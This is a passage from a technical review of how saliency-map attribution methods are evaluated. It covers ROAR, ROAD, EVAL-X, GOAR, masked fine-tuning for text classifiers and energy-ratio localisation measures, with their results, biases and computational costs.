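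The evidence that ROAD makes the two removal orders agree more is weaker. The improvement is large on CIFAR-10, but on Food 101, which has bigger photographs, the two orders do not agree at all under ROAD and agree somewhat better with the mean colour. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' curves are very close together on Food 101, so small differences can change their ranking. They also argue that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method might be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. That is a fair point, but it also means that high agreement on CIFAR-10 does not show that the shared ranking is correct.

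ROAD queries the original model, so it avoids the objection that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one the attribution explains, but it does not fully avoid distribution shift. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for CIFAR-10 after removing the pixels that integrated gradients with SmoothGrad ranks highest.

| Pixels removed | Mean colour, retrained | Mean colour, original model | Interpolation, retrained | Interpolation, original model |
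|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.94 | 44.06 | 69.72 | 67.66 |
| 50% | 74.95 | 14.67 | 67.52 | 45.63 |
| 90% | 65.18 | 10.90 | 60.37 | 24.55 |

When 10% of the pixels are removed, interpolation shrinks the gap between the original and the retrained model from 31 points to 2. When 90% are removed, the gap is still 36 points, so much of the original model's failure at that level comes from the images being unfamiliar. ROAD's results are therefore most credible when it removes few pixels.

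### EVAL-X: one evaluator trained on random masks

Mask leakage is more severe when a neural network learns to produce the explanations. Some methods train a selector, which chooses a few features to keep, together with a predictor, which predicts the class from them. Training rewards both when the prediction is correct. The selector can therefore learn to classify the input and encode the class in its choice of features.

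Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show this with L2X, one such method, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. L2X kept a single pixel from each picture, and its predictor still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. No single pixel holds enough information for that, but the choice of pixel acts as a code for the digit. ROAR would not detect this, because a new model trained on the same masked pictures would also learn the code.

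Their alternative, EVAL-X, trains one evaluator model for all the explanations. During training, a coin toss for each feature decides whether the evaluator sees it. With $m(x,r)$ for the input after hiding every feature whose toss $r_i$ came up 0, training looks for the evaluator $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y\mid m(x,r))\big], \qquad r_i \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(0.5)$$

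The tosses do not depend on the picture, so the positions of the holes carry no information about the label for the evaluator to learn. The tester then shows the evaluator only the features that an explanation selects and measures the evaluator's accuracy. Jethani and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained evaluator would give the correct class probabilities for every possible set of features. Because the tosses are independent of the data, the objective is an average over all those sets, and the correct probabilities maximise the term for each set.

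The table gives accuracy in per cent on MNIST. INVASE is another selector method, and REAL-X is the method that Jethani and colleagues propose.

| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X's score falls to roughly that of a model that always gives the same answer. REAL-X has an advantage here because it trains its own predictor on random masks, the same way the evaluator is trained.

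Leakage can also lead an explanation to omit a feature that matters. In one of the paper's artificial datasets, the sign of an eleventh feature decides which of two rules produces the label. A selector can pick only the features used by the rule that applies, and the predictor can infer the sign from that choice. L2X selected the eleventh feature 24% of the time, while REAL-X always selected it. In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, a blood test may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk, and the explanation would show the scan without the blood test.

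One evaluator must handle a huge number of feature sets. The artificial datasets have 11 features and so only 2,048 sets, and Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model for each. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than those models but ranked the methods in the same order. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and a random mask leaves about 392 of them visible, so the evaluator is almost never trained on an image with only one visible pixel. Its low score for L2X could be partly due to the unfamiliarity of such inputs. Like ROAR, EVAL-X measures how much the selected features reveal about the label, which may differ from how much a particular trained model relied on them.

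### Blurring a map can improve its score

The shape of the removed region can also make a map look better than it is. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, start from the data processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that no calculation on data can add information about where the data came from.

Let $A$ be a saliency map for a picture $X$, and let $Z$ stand for the model and the attribution method behind the map. Now process the map, for instance by blurring it, without consulting the model, the picture or the label, and call the result $\tilde A$. Then

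$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

The blurred map contains no more information about the model than the original map, so extra information cannot explain any improvement in its ROAR score.

Song and colleagues prove that such improvements are possible even when the processing removes all the information the map contained about the model. Their example has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals the first pixel. Half of the maps rank the first pixel higher and half the second, depending on $Z$. The tester sets the higher-ranked pixel to zero. When that is the second pixel, the first still gives the label, so the best retrained classifier is right 75% of the time overall. The processing then replaces every map with one that ranks the first pixel higher. The maps are now identical and contain no information about $Z$, but the tester always removes the first pixel, so accuracy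 drops to 50% and the score improves.

The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. The fixed ranking in the example happens to put the label's pixel first, and the opposite ranking would leave accuracy at 100%.

The inequality also does not imply that a blurred map is a worse explanation. The average of ten thermometer readings contains no more information than the ten readings, but it is usually closer to the true temperature than any one of them. Blurring a noisy map may similarly make its ranking of the pixels more accurate. Showing that ROAR rewards shape itself requires comparing regions that have nothing to do with the model.

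Song and colleagues did this on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 kinds of birds. In one condition they removed random scattered pixels, and in the other a single random rectangle of the same total area. The retrained classifiers had these accuracies, in per cent:

| Share of the picture removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
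| One random rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

The scattered pixels and the rectangle are both chosen without using the model or the picture, yet at 90% removal their results differ by more than 56 points. Removing scattered pixels leaves neighbours that carry nearly the same information, while removing a rectangle takes out whole parts of the bird. ROAR's usual random control removes scattered pixels, so a map that marks compact regions can beat it by a wide margin without identifying anything the model uses.

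Song and colleagues next blurred real saliency maps in two ways. A Gaussian filter replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it, and max-pooling replaces it with the largest value in a 3 by 3 square. They tested nine attribution methods and baselines on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CUB-200 at removal levels of 10%, 30% and 50%, which gives 81 comparisons for each operation. Under ROAR, the Gaussian filter lowered accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of the 81 comparisons, and max-pooling did so in 74. Under ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76. The counts don't measure the size of the effect. Each accuracy is an average of five trials, and some of the differences are small. The effect was strongest on CUB-200. Results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, probably because its maps are already smooth.

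They also measured each map's total variation, which adds up the differences between adjacent pixels and is low for smooth maps. Across methods, accuracy after removal rose almost linearly with total variation. A linear fit accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the collection and the share removed. This is a correlation across a few methods, so it can't show whether smooth maps score well because of their shape or because the methods that produce them are better.

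ROAD's interpolation may add to the advantage of smooth maps. It can restore a single missing pixel almost perfectly from its neighbours, but in the middle of a large hole it produces only a featureless gradient. If a map marks scattered pixels, removing them would therefore do little damage, however well the map ranked them.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) had already come across the effect in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, while testing their own method, InputIBA. InputIBA adds noise to as much of the input as it can without changing the prediction, and marks the parts that must stay clear. In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse than Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, a method that searches for a smooth region sufficient for the prediction. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the other two did better because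 their maps were smooth. When they smoothed the InputIBA maps and changed nothing else, the three methods scored about the same.

The smoothing closed only a small gap between methods that were all doing well. In the same test, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation hardly lowered accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone, and Zhang and colleagues did not try smoothing either one. Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation next to ROAR and ROAD scores, rather than giving up either measure, so that readers can see when a ranking of methods might be a ranking of smoothness.

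### What this means for VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared

Hooker and colleagues left open why squaring the noisy gradients before averaging them makes such a difference. A plausible explanation is that it produces a smoother map. Noisy gradients at adjacent pixels often have opposite signs but similar sizes. SmoothGrad averages the signed values, which can leave a speckled map. Squaring the gradient of a single picture removes the signs but keeps the speckle. Squaring first and then averaging estimates the typical size of the gradient at each pixel, which probably varies slowly across the picture. This would explain why neither squaring nor averaging achieved much by itself.

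The results for random rectangles show that the shape of the removed region can be enough to cause a drop in accuracy as large as the one Hooker and colleagues saw. With 90% of the pixels removed, a random rectangle lowered accuracy on CUB-200 about as far as VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did on Birdsnap. Both datasets contain bird photographs, but the training differed, so only the rough size of the numbers is comparable.

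The two methods' lead is also less stable than it appeared in the original experiments. Rong and colleagues applied all these variants to integrated gradients on CIFAR-10. When they filled removed pixels with the mean colour and retrained the model, plain integrated gradients did best and SmoothGrad did worst if the top-ranked pixels were removed first. When they switched to interpolation, SmoothGrad moved to first place, and VarGrad came last in both removal orders. With guided backpropagation, however, SmoothGrad-Squared was still among the best methods under ROAD.

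There is also evidence that the maps highlight informative pixels. Under KAR on Birdsnap, a classifier trained on the tenth of the pixels that VarGrad ranks highest was much more accurate than one trained on a random tenth. A compact patch in an arbitrary place would be unlikely to beat the random pixels, which are scattered over the whole bird. Mask leakage may have contributed to this result, and on ImageNet the random tenth gave the more accurate classifier.

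VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared probably do mark informative regions on some datasets, but their very large lead under ROAR is poor evidence of how faithful they are. A stricter control would give each image the VarGrad map of a different image. The removed regions would be just as smooth but unrelated to the image's content, so smoothness could not explain any advantage the correct maps still had.

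### GOAR: removing directions instead of pixels

ROAR, ROAD and EVAL-X all remove a pixel completely or leave it untouched. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, argue that this makes the tests insensitive to differences between attributions. Suppose two pictures from different classes differ by 1 in their first pixel and by 2 in their second, and either difference is enough to distinguish them. One attribution scores the two pixels 1 and 2, matching the real difference, and another scores them 2 and 1. Accuracy falls only after both pixels are removed, so both attributions get the same test result.

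The result also depends on the choice of coordinates. If the axes were chosen so that one ran straight from the first picture to the second, removing that one coordinate would erase the whole difference between them.

GOAR treats the attribution as a direction in the space of all possible pictures and moves the picture against it:

1. Compute the attribution $v$ for each picture $x$.
2. Subtract a multiple of it, $\tilde x = x - \lambda v$, for several strengths $\lambda$.
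3. Add a little noise and clean up the result with a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic pictures by removing noise step by step.
4. Retrain a classifier at each strength and count the pictures that it has misclassified at that strength or any lower one.

The count in step 4 is cumulative because a picture can move too far. Suppose one class is centred on +1 and the other on −1. Moving each class by 1 towards the other makes them overlap. If each moves by 2, they swap places, so a new classifier can separate them again.

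The clean-up in step 3 guards against leakage. Subtracting a map leaves a faint pattern in the picture, and a new classifier can learn the class from that pattern. When Park and colleagues skipped this step, every attribution method did worse than a random direction, as often happens under ROAR.

In one experiment, Park and colleagues used inputs with 64 features, each centred on +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and mixed increasing amounts of noise into a correct attribution. GOAR's scores got worse as the noise increased. ROAR and ROAD gave the same result at every noise level, because any one remaining feature is nearly always enough to identify the class.

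They also compared the tests on models whose workings are known, using OpenXAI, a benchmark that treats the weights of a simple model, such as logistic regression, as the correct attribution. One of its measures is the overlap between an attribution's top features and the model's. The table shows how strongly each test's results correlated with that overlap. A value near 1 means that attributions that match the model better also score better on the test.

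| Dataset | GOAR | ROAR | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.97 | −0.75 | −0.48 |
| Heloc | 0.95 | −0.63 | −0.52 |
| Synthetic | 0.66 | −0.87 | −0.24 |

The negative values mean that ROAR and EVAL-X tended to rank the less accurate attributions higher. GOAR did best on nearly all of OpenXAI's measures. The exception was sign agreement on Adult, where GOAR's correlation was 0.15 and EVAL-X's was 0.75.

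This comparison somewhat favours GOAR. In a logistic regression, the gradient of the class score is the list of weights, so the gradient is correct by definition. It is also the direction in which the score changes fastest, and GOAR measures what happens when a picture moves along a direction. Integrated gradients multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from the baseline, because it is meant to show how much the feature contributed in a given case. The benchmark treats this as an error. The high scores GOAR gives the gradient and SmoothGrad on real data may partly reflect the same bias.

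Park and colleagues accept that removing whole pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank individual pixels, which is how most people use a saliency map. GOAR still retrains, so it too evaluates models other than the one the attribution explains. It needs a diffusion model suited to the data, and cleaning up all of CIFAR-10 took three to four minutes on one graphics card. The diffusion model may also fail to remove unnatural patterns that change slowly across a picture. Smooth saliency maps are the most likely to leave such patterns, so a map's smoothness could affect its GOAR score as well.

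## What retraining costs and what is done to avoid it

ROAR, KAR and GOAR all train new classifiers, and Hooker and colleagues say retraining is the part of ROAR that requires the most computation. They tested 18 pixel rankings on three datasets, both removing and keeping the top-ranked pixels at five fractions, and trained five networks on each altered dataset. Each network took 32,000 training steps on ImageNet and 20,000 on Food 101 or Birdsnap, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of pictures.

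| Item | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Altered datasets | 18 × 5 × 2 × 3 | 540 |
| Training runs | 540 × 5 | 2,700 |
| Steps on ImageNet | 900 × 32,000 | 28.8 million |
| Steps on Food 101 and Birdsnap | 1,800 × 20,000 | 36 million |
| All steps | 28.8 million + 36 million | 64.8 million |

The figure of 540 comes from Hooker and colleagues, and the other totals are calculated here. To convert steps to time, Rieger and Hansen use a published figure of 29 hours for training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with eight P100 graphics cards. At that rate, the 900 ImageNet runs alone would take about three years on the eight cards. The runs are independent, so a large company can do them in parallel, and newer cards are faster. But a university group may have only one such machine.

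Testing one more attribution method takes 5 × 5 = 25 training runs per dataset for removal alone, or about 30 days on the same eight cards for ImageNet. Testing with KAR as well doubles that. The random control takes another 25 runs unless the tester can reuse published results, which is safe only if the new networks are trained in exactly the same way. In Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, for example, a difference in how they prepared the pictures may have lowered accuracy on every altered dataset by two or three percentage points.

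### Attributions for the training set

ROAR also needs an attribution for every training picture, because the tester has to alter the training data. Let $a$ be the cost of one attribution, $F$ the number of fractions, $R$ the number of repeat runs and $\tau$ the cost of one training run. Leaving out the small cost of testing the new models, one method on one dataset costs

$$C_{\mathrm{ROAR}} = (n_{\mathrm{train}} + n_{\mathrm{test}})\,a + F R\,\tau$$

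A deletion test on $n$ pictures, with $K$ runs of the model per picture at a cost of $p$ each, costs

$$C_{\mathrm{deletion}} = n\,a + n K\,p$$

ImageNet has about 1.33 million training and test pictures. Integrated gradients with 25 steps takes 25 gradient evaluations per picture, and SmoothGrad repeats this for 15 noisy copies, for a total of 375 evaluations per picture and about 500 million overall. A ResNet-50 training run commonly goes through the training pictures 90 times, which takes about 115 million gradient evaluations. The attributions therefore take as much computation as four or five of the 25 training runs that follow. The tester computes them once and uses them for every fraction.

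With a slower attribution method, explaining the pictures can take longer than retraining. Zhang and colleagues report that their own method, InputIBA, takes 24 seconds to explain one picture of ImageNet size on a single graphics card. Explaining all 1.33 million pictures would take that card about 370 days. At Rieger and Hansen's rate, the 25 training runs would take one card of an older type 242 days. For a method like this, speeding up retraining would remove less than half of the total computing time.

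The deletion test avoids both problems. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs on 2,000 ImageNet pictures. At 225 forward passes per picture, that makes 450,000, about a third of the number needed to go through the ImageNet training set once, and the test doesn't need the backward passes that training does. Computing the 2,000 InputIBA maps would take about 13 hours.

### Leaving ROAR out or running it small

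Hooker and colleagues write that the breadth of their experiments made it impossible to include more methods. They published their code so that others could add to the comparison.

Rieger and Hansen left ROAR out of their study. They estimated that using it to evaluate everything in the study would take 241 days on eight cards, which they call infeasible for most research groups. But that figure corresponds to eight rankings (six attribution methods and two controls) on only one network. The study covered five networks on ImageNet, so the full comparison would have taken several times as long. They wanted a measure that groups with few resources could use, including those working on medical AI in poorer countries.

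The omission matters because their measure, IROF, which removes whole image segments without retraining, gives nearly the opposite results from ROAR. On all five networks, every attribution method beat the random control, and all but one beat the Sobel edge filter. SmoothGrad scored better than the plain gradient, whereas Hooker and colleagues found it did worse. The disagreement could come from removing segments instead of single pixels, from distribution shift, or from the way the two studies handled negative scores. A ROAR run on the same segments would have helped distinguish these explanations.

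Zhang and colleagues ran ROAR only on CIFAR-10 because, they say, every attribution method needs a retrained model at every level of removal, which takes a lot of computation. Their other image tests used ImageNet and a VGG-16, so the ROAR result concerns a different classifier, trained on images of 32 by 32 pixels. The methods that did well under ROAR also did well in the insertion and deletion tests on ImageNet.

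Agreement of this kind isn't guaranteed. When Cai and colleagues ran ROAR on three small datasets in 2025, the ranking of the methods changed from one dataset to the next, so there is little reason to expect any one dataset to predict the ranking on ImageNet. They too avoided full retraining on ImageNet, training only the last layer. Song and colleagues' 2026 experiments on smoothness did not use ImageNet. The amount of computation required is a likely reason in both cases. Using a small dataset saves a lot of time. Rong and colleagues needed about 65 minutes to score integrated gradients with ROAR on CIFAR-10, compared with the 30 days estimated above for ImageNet, although the hardware differed.

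### Fewer runs and partial retraining

A tester can also keep the large dataset and train fewer networks. Training once per altered dataset instead of five times cuts the computation by 80%. Hooker and colleagues report very little variation between runs, so a single run would almost certainly have shown the gap of more than 50 points between SmoothGrad-Squared and the random control on ImageNet. One run could not have settled whether guided backpropagation beats random removal at 10%, where the gap was 0.36 points. With only one run, a failure would also go unnoticed.

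Cutting the number of fractions is riskier, because redundant features can delay the drop in accuracy, and a tester who checks only two or three fractions may miss where it happens. Five is already a compromise. Hooker and colleagues point out that retraining after removing each pixel doesn't scale to data of this kind, and a 224 by 224 pixel image would need 50,176 rounds of training. They also reduced tuning by choosing the training settings once for each dataset and using them for every altered version, though those settings may suit some versions better than others.

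Fine-tuning the explained model, as Cai and colleagues do in KAFT, takes less compute per run than full retraining but protects less against distribution shift. In their ImageNet experiments, a ResNet-50 with a retrained last layer reached 38.11% accuracy after random removal of half the pixels. Hooker and colleagues' fully retrained networks reached 63.53% after random removal of 90%. The two studies used different replacement values and training routines, but a gap this large suggests that the last layer alone can't learn to ignore the replaced pixels, which the earlier layers still process as part of the scene.

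### Text classifiers

Developers usually make a text classifier by fine-tuning, which means taking a language model pretrained on a large body of writing and training it further on labelled examples. A tester can repeat the fine-tuning alone for each altered dataset. But the model keeps what it learned from intact writing, and may be able to guess a masked word from the words around it. ROAR on text is therefore milder than Hooker and colleagues' version, in which every network starts from random weights.

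In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) ran ROAR on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT, a language model pretrained on legal writing, on 2,182 cases to predict whether the court found a human rights violation. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.77 on intact text, where 1 is perfect.

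Namazov and colleagues were mainly interested in two methods that pick out passages. MaRC searches for a mask that leaves enough text visible to support the prediction, and ISR tries several attribution methods on each case and keeps the selection that changes the prediction most. Both did well on comprehensiveness, and MaRC also did best on sufficiency. But the methods select different amounts of text, which can affect both scores. The researchers used ROAR as a check because it removes the same share of text for every method. They scored every token in the training, validation and test cases, masked the top $k$ per cent, retrained the classifier and repeated this for values of $k$ from 0 to 100.

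The methods ranked differently under ROAR than on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, where higher scores are better. On those two measures, attention weights had scored 0.26 and 0.42, about the same as a random selection (0.25 and 0.45) and far below MaRC (0.61 and 0.78). Under ROAR, attention did best. MaRC and ISR also caused large drops, with ISR ahead of MaRC. Namazov and colleagues suggest that MaRC and ISR depend on whole passages, while ROAR tests the ranking of single tokens. They removed tokens by signed score, so words that counted strongly against the prediction stayed in the text for the first rounds. They leave ranking by absolute size to later work.

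With integrated gradients, the score in this test dropped steeply and then spiked. Each round only removes words, so the remaining words can't have become more informative. Variation between training runs or mask leakage could cause such a rise. With only 334 test cases, a score near 77% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so small differences between the methods are not reliable.

Expert review, not retraining, limited this study. Namazov and colleagues had a legal expert judge the selected passages for only ten cases, and they give the cost, thousands of euros, as the reason for stopping there. Retraining for nine rankings at ten levels of removal would take 90 short runs, which at an hour each is less than four days on one graphics card.

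### Training one model to tolerate masks

Another way to avoid repeated retraining is to train once, with masked inputs included in the training data. EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator this way, while *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* trains the classifier itself, so the model being tested is also the one in use.

The procedure uses RoBERTa, which learned during pretraining to fill in masked words. Such models usually see only 12% or 15% of the words masked, while a deletion test goes up to 100%, and ordinary fine-tuning on intact text can make the model forget how to treat a mask. The researchers therefore change the fine-tuning:

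1. Leave every other text in each training batch intact, so that the model stays good at its normal task.
2. For each remaining text, draw a masking rate $r$ at random between 0 and 1.
3. Mask each token of that text with probability $r$.
4. Decide when to stop training by checking the model on both an intact and a randomly masked copy of the validation data.

The test is the same as Recursive ROAR, again in steps of 10% of the tokens, but without retraining the model. As with EVAL-X, training with random masks also guards against mask leakage.

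Fine-tuning the smaller RoBERTa on 314,162 training pairs of sentences took 6 hours and 39 minutes on one graphics card. Testing then took two minutes, not counting the time to compute attributions, which the tester needs only for the 9,815 test pairs. Recursive ROAR would need ten such training runs for every attribution method, or about 66 hours, and it would also need new attributions for the training pairs at each step.

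#### Whether the masked texts are really familiar

The approach depends on the model treating masked text as normal input. The researchers checked this in two ways, one of which used fully masked texts. Only the length of such a text is visible, so a model that copes with masks should do at least as well as one that always gives the most common answer. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this baseline, while those with masked fine-tuning matched it.

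The other check, a statistical test called MaSF, looks at the values inside the network. For each internal value $z$, it uses randomly masked validation texts to estimate how often the value $Z$ is at most that high, and computes

$$p = \min\big(P(Z \le z),\; 1 - P(Z \le z)\big)$$

A small $p$ means the value is unusually low or high. A network has thousands of internal values and some will look unusual by chance, so the test combines the results. Within a layer, it sorts the $N$ values of $p$ from smallest to largest and takes the minimum of $p_i N / i$. For example, three values of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.6 give 0.03, 0.3 and 0.6, so the result for the layer is 0.03. A further step combines the results from all the layers.

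The tester needs to run this check for each attribution method, because a method's masks are not random and might produce texts unlike any in training. Masked texts passed consistently only after masked fine-tuning. A few datasets failed at 100% masking, which the researchers blame on the small number of fully masked texts in the validation data. The test can detect unfamiliar inputs, but passing it doesn't prove that the inputs are familiar.

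#### What the test found

The table gives RACU scores in per cent for sentences from film reviews and for artificial questions that need two facts. A score of zero means no better than random masking. "Size" means the tester ignored the minus signs.

| Method | Reviews, masked fine-tuning | Reviews, Recursive ROAR | Questions, masked fine-tuning | Questions, Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
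| Gradient, size | 40.4 | 26.1 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| Gradient times input, size | 23.5 | 18.6 | 92.0 | 48.1 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −12.2 | – | 65.7 | – |
| Integrated gradients, size | 45.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 42.0 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6 | – | 136.3 | – |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | – | 136.0 | – |
| Beam search | 187.3 | – | 139.2 | – |

Leave-one-out masks each token on its own and records how much the output changes. Beam search looks for the masking order that most reduces the model's performance, keeping the ten best candidates at each step.

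Scores above 100% are possible because RACU uses performance on a fully masked text as its baseline, and a signed method can push performance below that. For example, a negative review might call a film dull but praise its great music. Masking "dull" first leaves "great", and the model then gives the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. A signed method therefore gets credit for steering the model to the opposite label as well as for finding what it relied on, so its score isn't comparable with that of a method that ignores signs.

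The gradient-based methods all score higher than under Recursive ROAR. The researchers attribute this partly to the absence of mask leakage and partly to the model, since other work has found that gradients behave better in robust models. The comparison can't separate these two explanations, because both the model and the test changed. The researchers also write that scores vary less between runs than under Recursive ROAR, but the published confidence interval is wider for four of the six pairs in the table.

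Beam search does best in both columns where it appears. This is expected, because it optimises the quantity that the test measures. Zhang and Mcmillan's optimised maps for images show how such a search can exploit unfamiliar inputs. Training on masks should make that harder, but a high score still isn't independent evidence for the method. The search is also slow. It takes up to 10 × $T^2$ runs of the model for a text of $T$ tokens, or 100,000 for 100 tokens, and the researchers could not apply it to their longest texts.

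#### What masked fine-tuning gives up

Performance on intact text did not fall on any of the 16 datasets, although training needed up to about twice as many passes through the data. The larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to learn on two sets of artificial questions, in up to three of five runs. The researchers think better training settings would fix this.

The more serious restriction is that developers have to decide to use the test before they train the model. An auditor who receives a finished classifier can't use the test without fine-tuning the classifier again, and would then be testing a different model, as with ROAR. Researchers also can't use the test to find out whether masked fine-tuning makes attributions more faithful than ordinary fine-tuning does, because it isn't valid for a model that hasn't learned to handle masks.

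### Models too large to retrain

ROAR takes too much computation to be practical for large generative language models, which write text one token after another. If the tester has to start from random weights, $\tau$ covers a whole pretraining run and $n_{\mathrm{train}}$ covers all the text the model learned from. Testing one attribution method would then take 25 pretraining runs. It is also unclear what the tester would remove, since a user wants to know which words of a prompt led to an answer, and pretraining text doesn't come as prompts with labelled answers.

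A tester can still fine-tune such a model as a classifier and run ROAR on that, but the result applies only to the classifier and its task. Masked fine-tuning doesn't carry over directly because generative models usually have no mask token. The paper that introduced the method proposes adding one by masking random input tokens during training, possibly in an extra round of pretraining, or converting the generative model into one that fills in masks. For models that follow instructions, it mentions stating in the prompt that some of the content is redacted. That would take almost no effort, but the tester would still have to check that the model treats redacted text as normal input.

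## Energy ratios: how much of the explanation falls on the right region

To compute an energy ratio, the tester chooses a region of the input that should matter, such as a box around the object in a photograph, and calculates how much of the attribution falls inside it. With $\phi_i \ge 0$ for the score of pixel $i$ and $B$ for the set of pixels in the region,

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i\in B}\phi_i}{\sum_{i}\phi_i}$$

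For example, a picture might have six pixels, three of them inside the box. If a map gives those three pixels scores of 3, 3 and 1, and gives each pixel outside the box a score of 1, the energy ratio is 7/10, or 0.70.

Once the map exists, the test only requires summing its values, without removing anything from the image or retraining the model, so it takes little more computation than producing the attributions. It can score a single map, and it works for models that are too large to retrain. Most of the work is annotation, because somebody has to mark the region in every picture. Photograph collections such as PASCAL VOC and COCO already include boxes or outlines, but a specialist would have to draw them for a new set of medical scans.

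### One measure with many names

"Energy ratio" is a description, and there doesn't seem to be a paper that defines a measure under exactly that name. Several papers use the energy-based pointing game, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, introduced together with a new attribution method. It extends an older test, the pointing game, which only checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the region. Other researchers use the same ratio, or something close to it, under different names:

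- *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) calls it the saliency ratio, and *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) calls it pixel energy. Both use a box around the object.
- "Proportional energy" is the name in Idiap's *Saliency map interpretability via IoU and IoDA use a single bounding box*, a discussion among software developers at a Swiss research institute. The code of mednet, a library for medical images, combines all the boxes in a picture into one region. It returns zero for an empty map, where the formula would divide by zero.
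- *Lost in Context* (2024) uses the outline of the object instead of a box. It calls the share inside the outline object volume attribution and the remainder context volume attribution.
- Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022), in *The Weighting Game*, use the outlines of all objects of the class. They widen the outlines by a few pixels, since the area just outside an object's edge may also help a model recognise it.
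- Relevance mass accuracy is the name in CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras, Osman and Samek that uses computer-generated scenes.
- Effective Heat Ratios, which Zhang and colleagues proposed with InputIBA, compare a map with the object's location to measure how fine-grained the map is.

The ratio can distinguish maps that the pointing game treats as equal. Raatikainen and Rahtu show a map for "zebra" with 61.6% of its attribution on the zebra and a map for "person" with 14.7% on the person. Both count as hits in the pointing game because the brightest pixel in each map falls on the correct object. A map with 64.6% of its attribution on a horse counts as a miss because its brightest pixel falls just outside the horse's outline.

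The two measures can also favour different attribution methods. *READ* (2026) tested methods on 300 video clips, with boxes around the hands and objects in 4,645 frames. MambaLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, placed its highest score inside a box more often, but the paper's own method placed a larger share of its positive attribution inside the boxes. This held for all three sizes of the video classifier. The better choice might therefore depend on whether a user wants only the single most important spot or reads the whole heatmap.

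### What moves the ratio besides the location

Squaring the scores in the six-pixel example gives 9, 9 and 1 inside the box and 1, 1 and 1 outside. The energy ratio rises from 0.70 to 19/22, or 0.86, although the order of the pixels is the same. ROAR would give both maps the same result, because Hooker and colleagues use the scores only to sort the pixels.

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, show the opposite change on a real map. They took a Grad-CAM++ map with values from 0 to 1 and raised each value to the power of one eighth. This brightens the faint areas, turning a value of 0.01 into 0.56. ROAD, which also depends only on the ranking, stayed at 0.71. An energy ratio would move towards the ratio for a map that is equally bright everywhere. Energy ratios are useful because they respond to differences a person can see, but this also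 lets a tester change the result by rescaling the maps.

A few extreme values can largely determine the energy ratio. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels and the box covers a quarter of them. A map that gives every pixel a score of 1 has an energy ratio of 0.25. Raising one pixel inside the box to 10,000 increases the ratio to 0.62, although the map still doesn't distinguish the other 2,499 pixels in the box from the background.

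*Restricting the Flow* (2020) reports this problem with real maps. On a ResNet-50, the plain gradient had the best energy ratio because a few pixels with extreme scores dominated the sum. The paper therefore uses a ranking instead. For a box containing $n$ pixels, it calculates what fraction of the picture's $n$ highest-scoring pixels lie in the box. This prevents extreme scores from dominating but ignores how much more important one pixel is than another.

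#### The level expected by chance

A map with the same score everywhere has an energy ratio equal to the region's share of the picture. A ratio of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance for a box that covers half the picture. If the box covers a tenth of the picture, a ratio of 0.5 means that pixels inside it receive, on average, nine times as much attribution as pixels outside.

Testers usually leave out pictures with large objects for this reason. *Restricting the Flow* used 11,849 ImageNet pictures whose boxes cover less than 33% of the image. Wang and colleagues set the limit at 50% and chose 500 ImageNet pictures at random from those with only one box for the class. They reported these energy ratios for a VGG-16, in per cent:

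| Method | Attribution inside the box |
|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 63.7 |
| Mask | 56.1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 49.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 44.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 42.4 |
| Gradient | 41.3 |
| RISE | 36.3 |

Score-CAM, the paper's own method, uses each of the small grids in a late layer of the network as a mask on the picture. It runs the network on each masked picture and gives more weight to grids that keep the class score high. The Mask method searches directly for a region whose removal changes the prediction.

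Score-CAM's lead is large, but the comparison doesn't include a uniform map as a baseline. The boxes can cover up to half of a picture, so a uniform map might score 20%, 30% or more. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how far the lower results are above chance.

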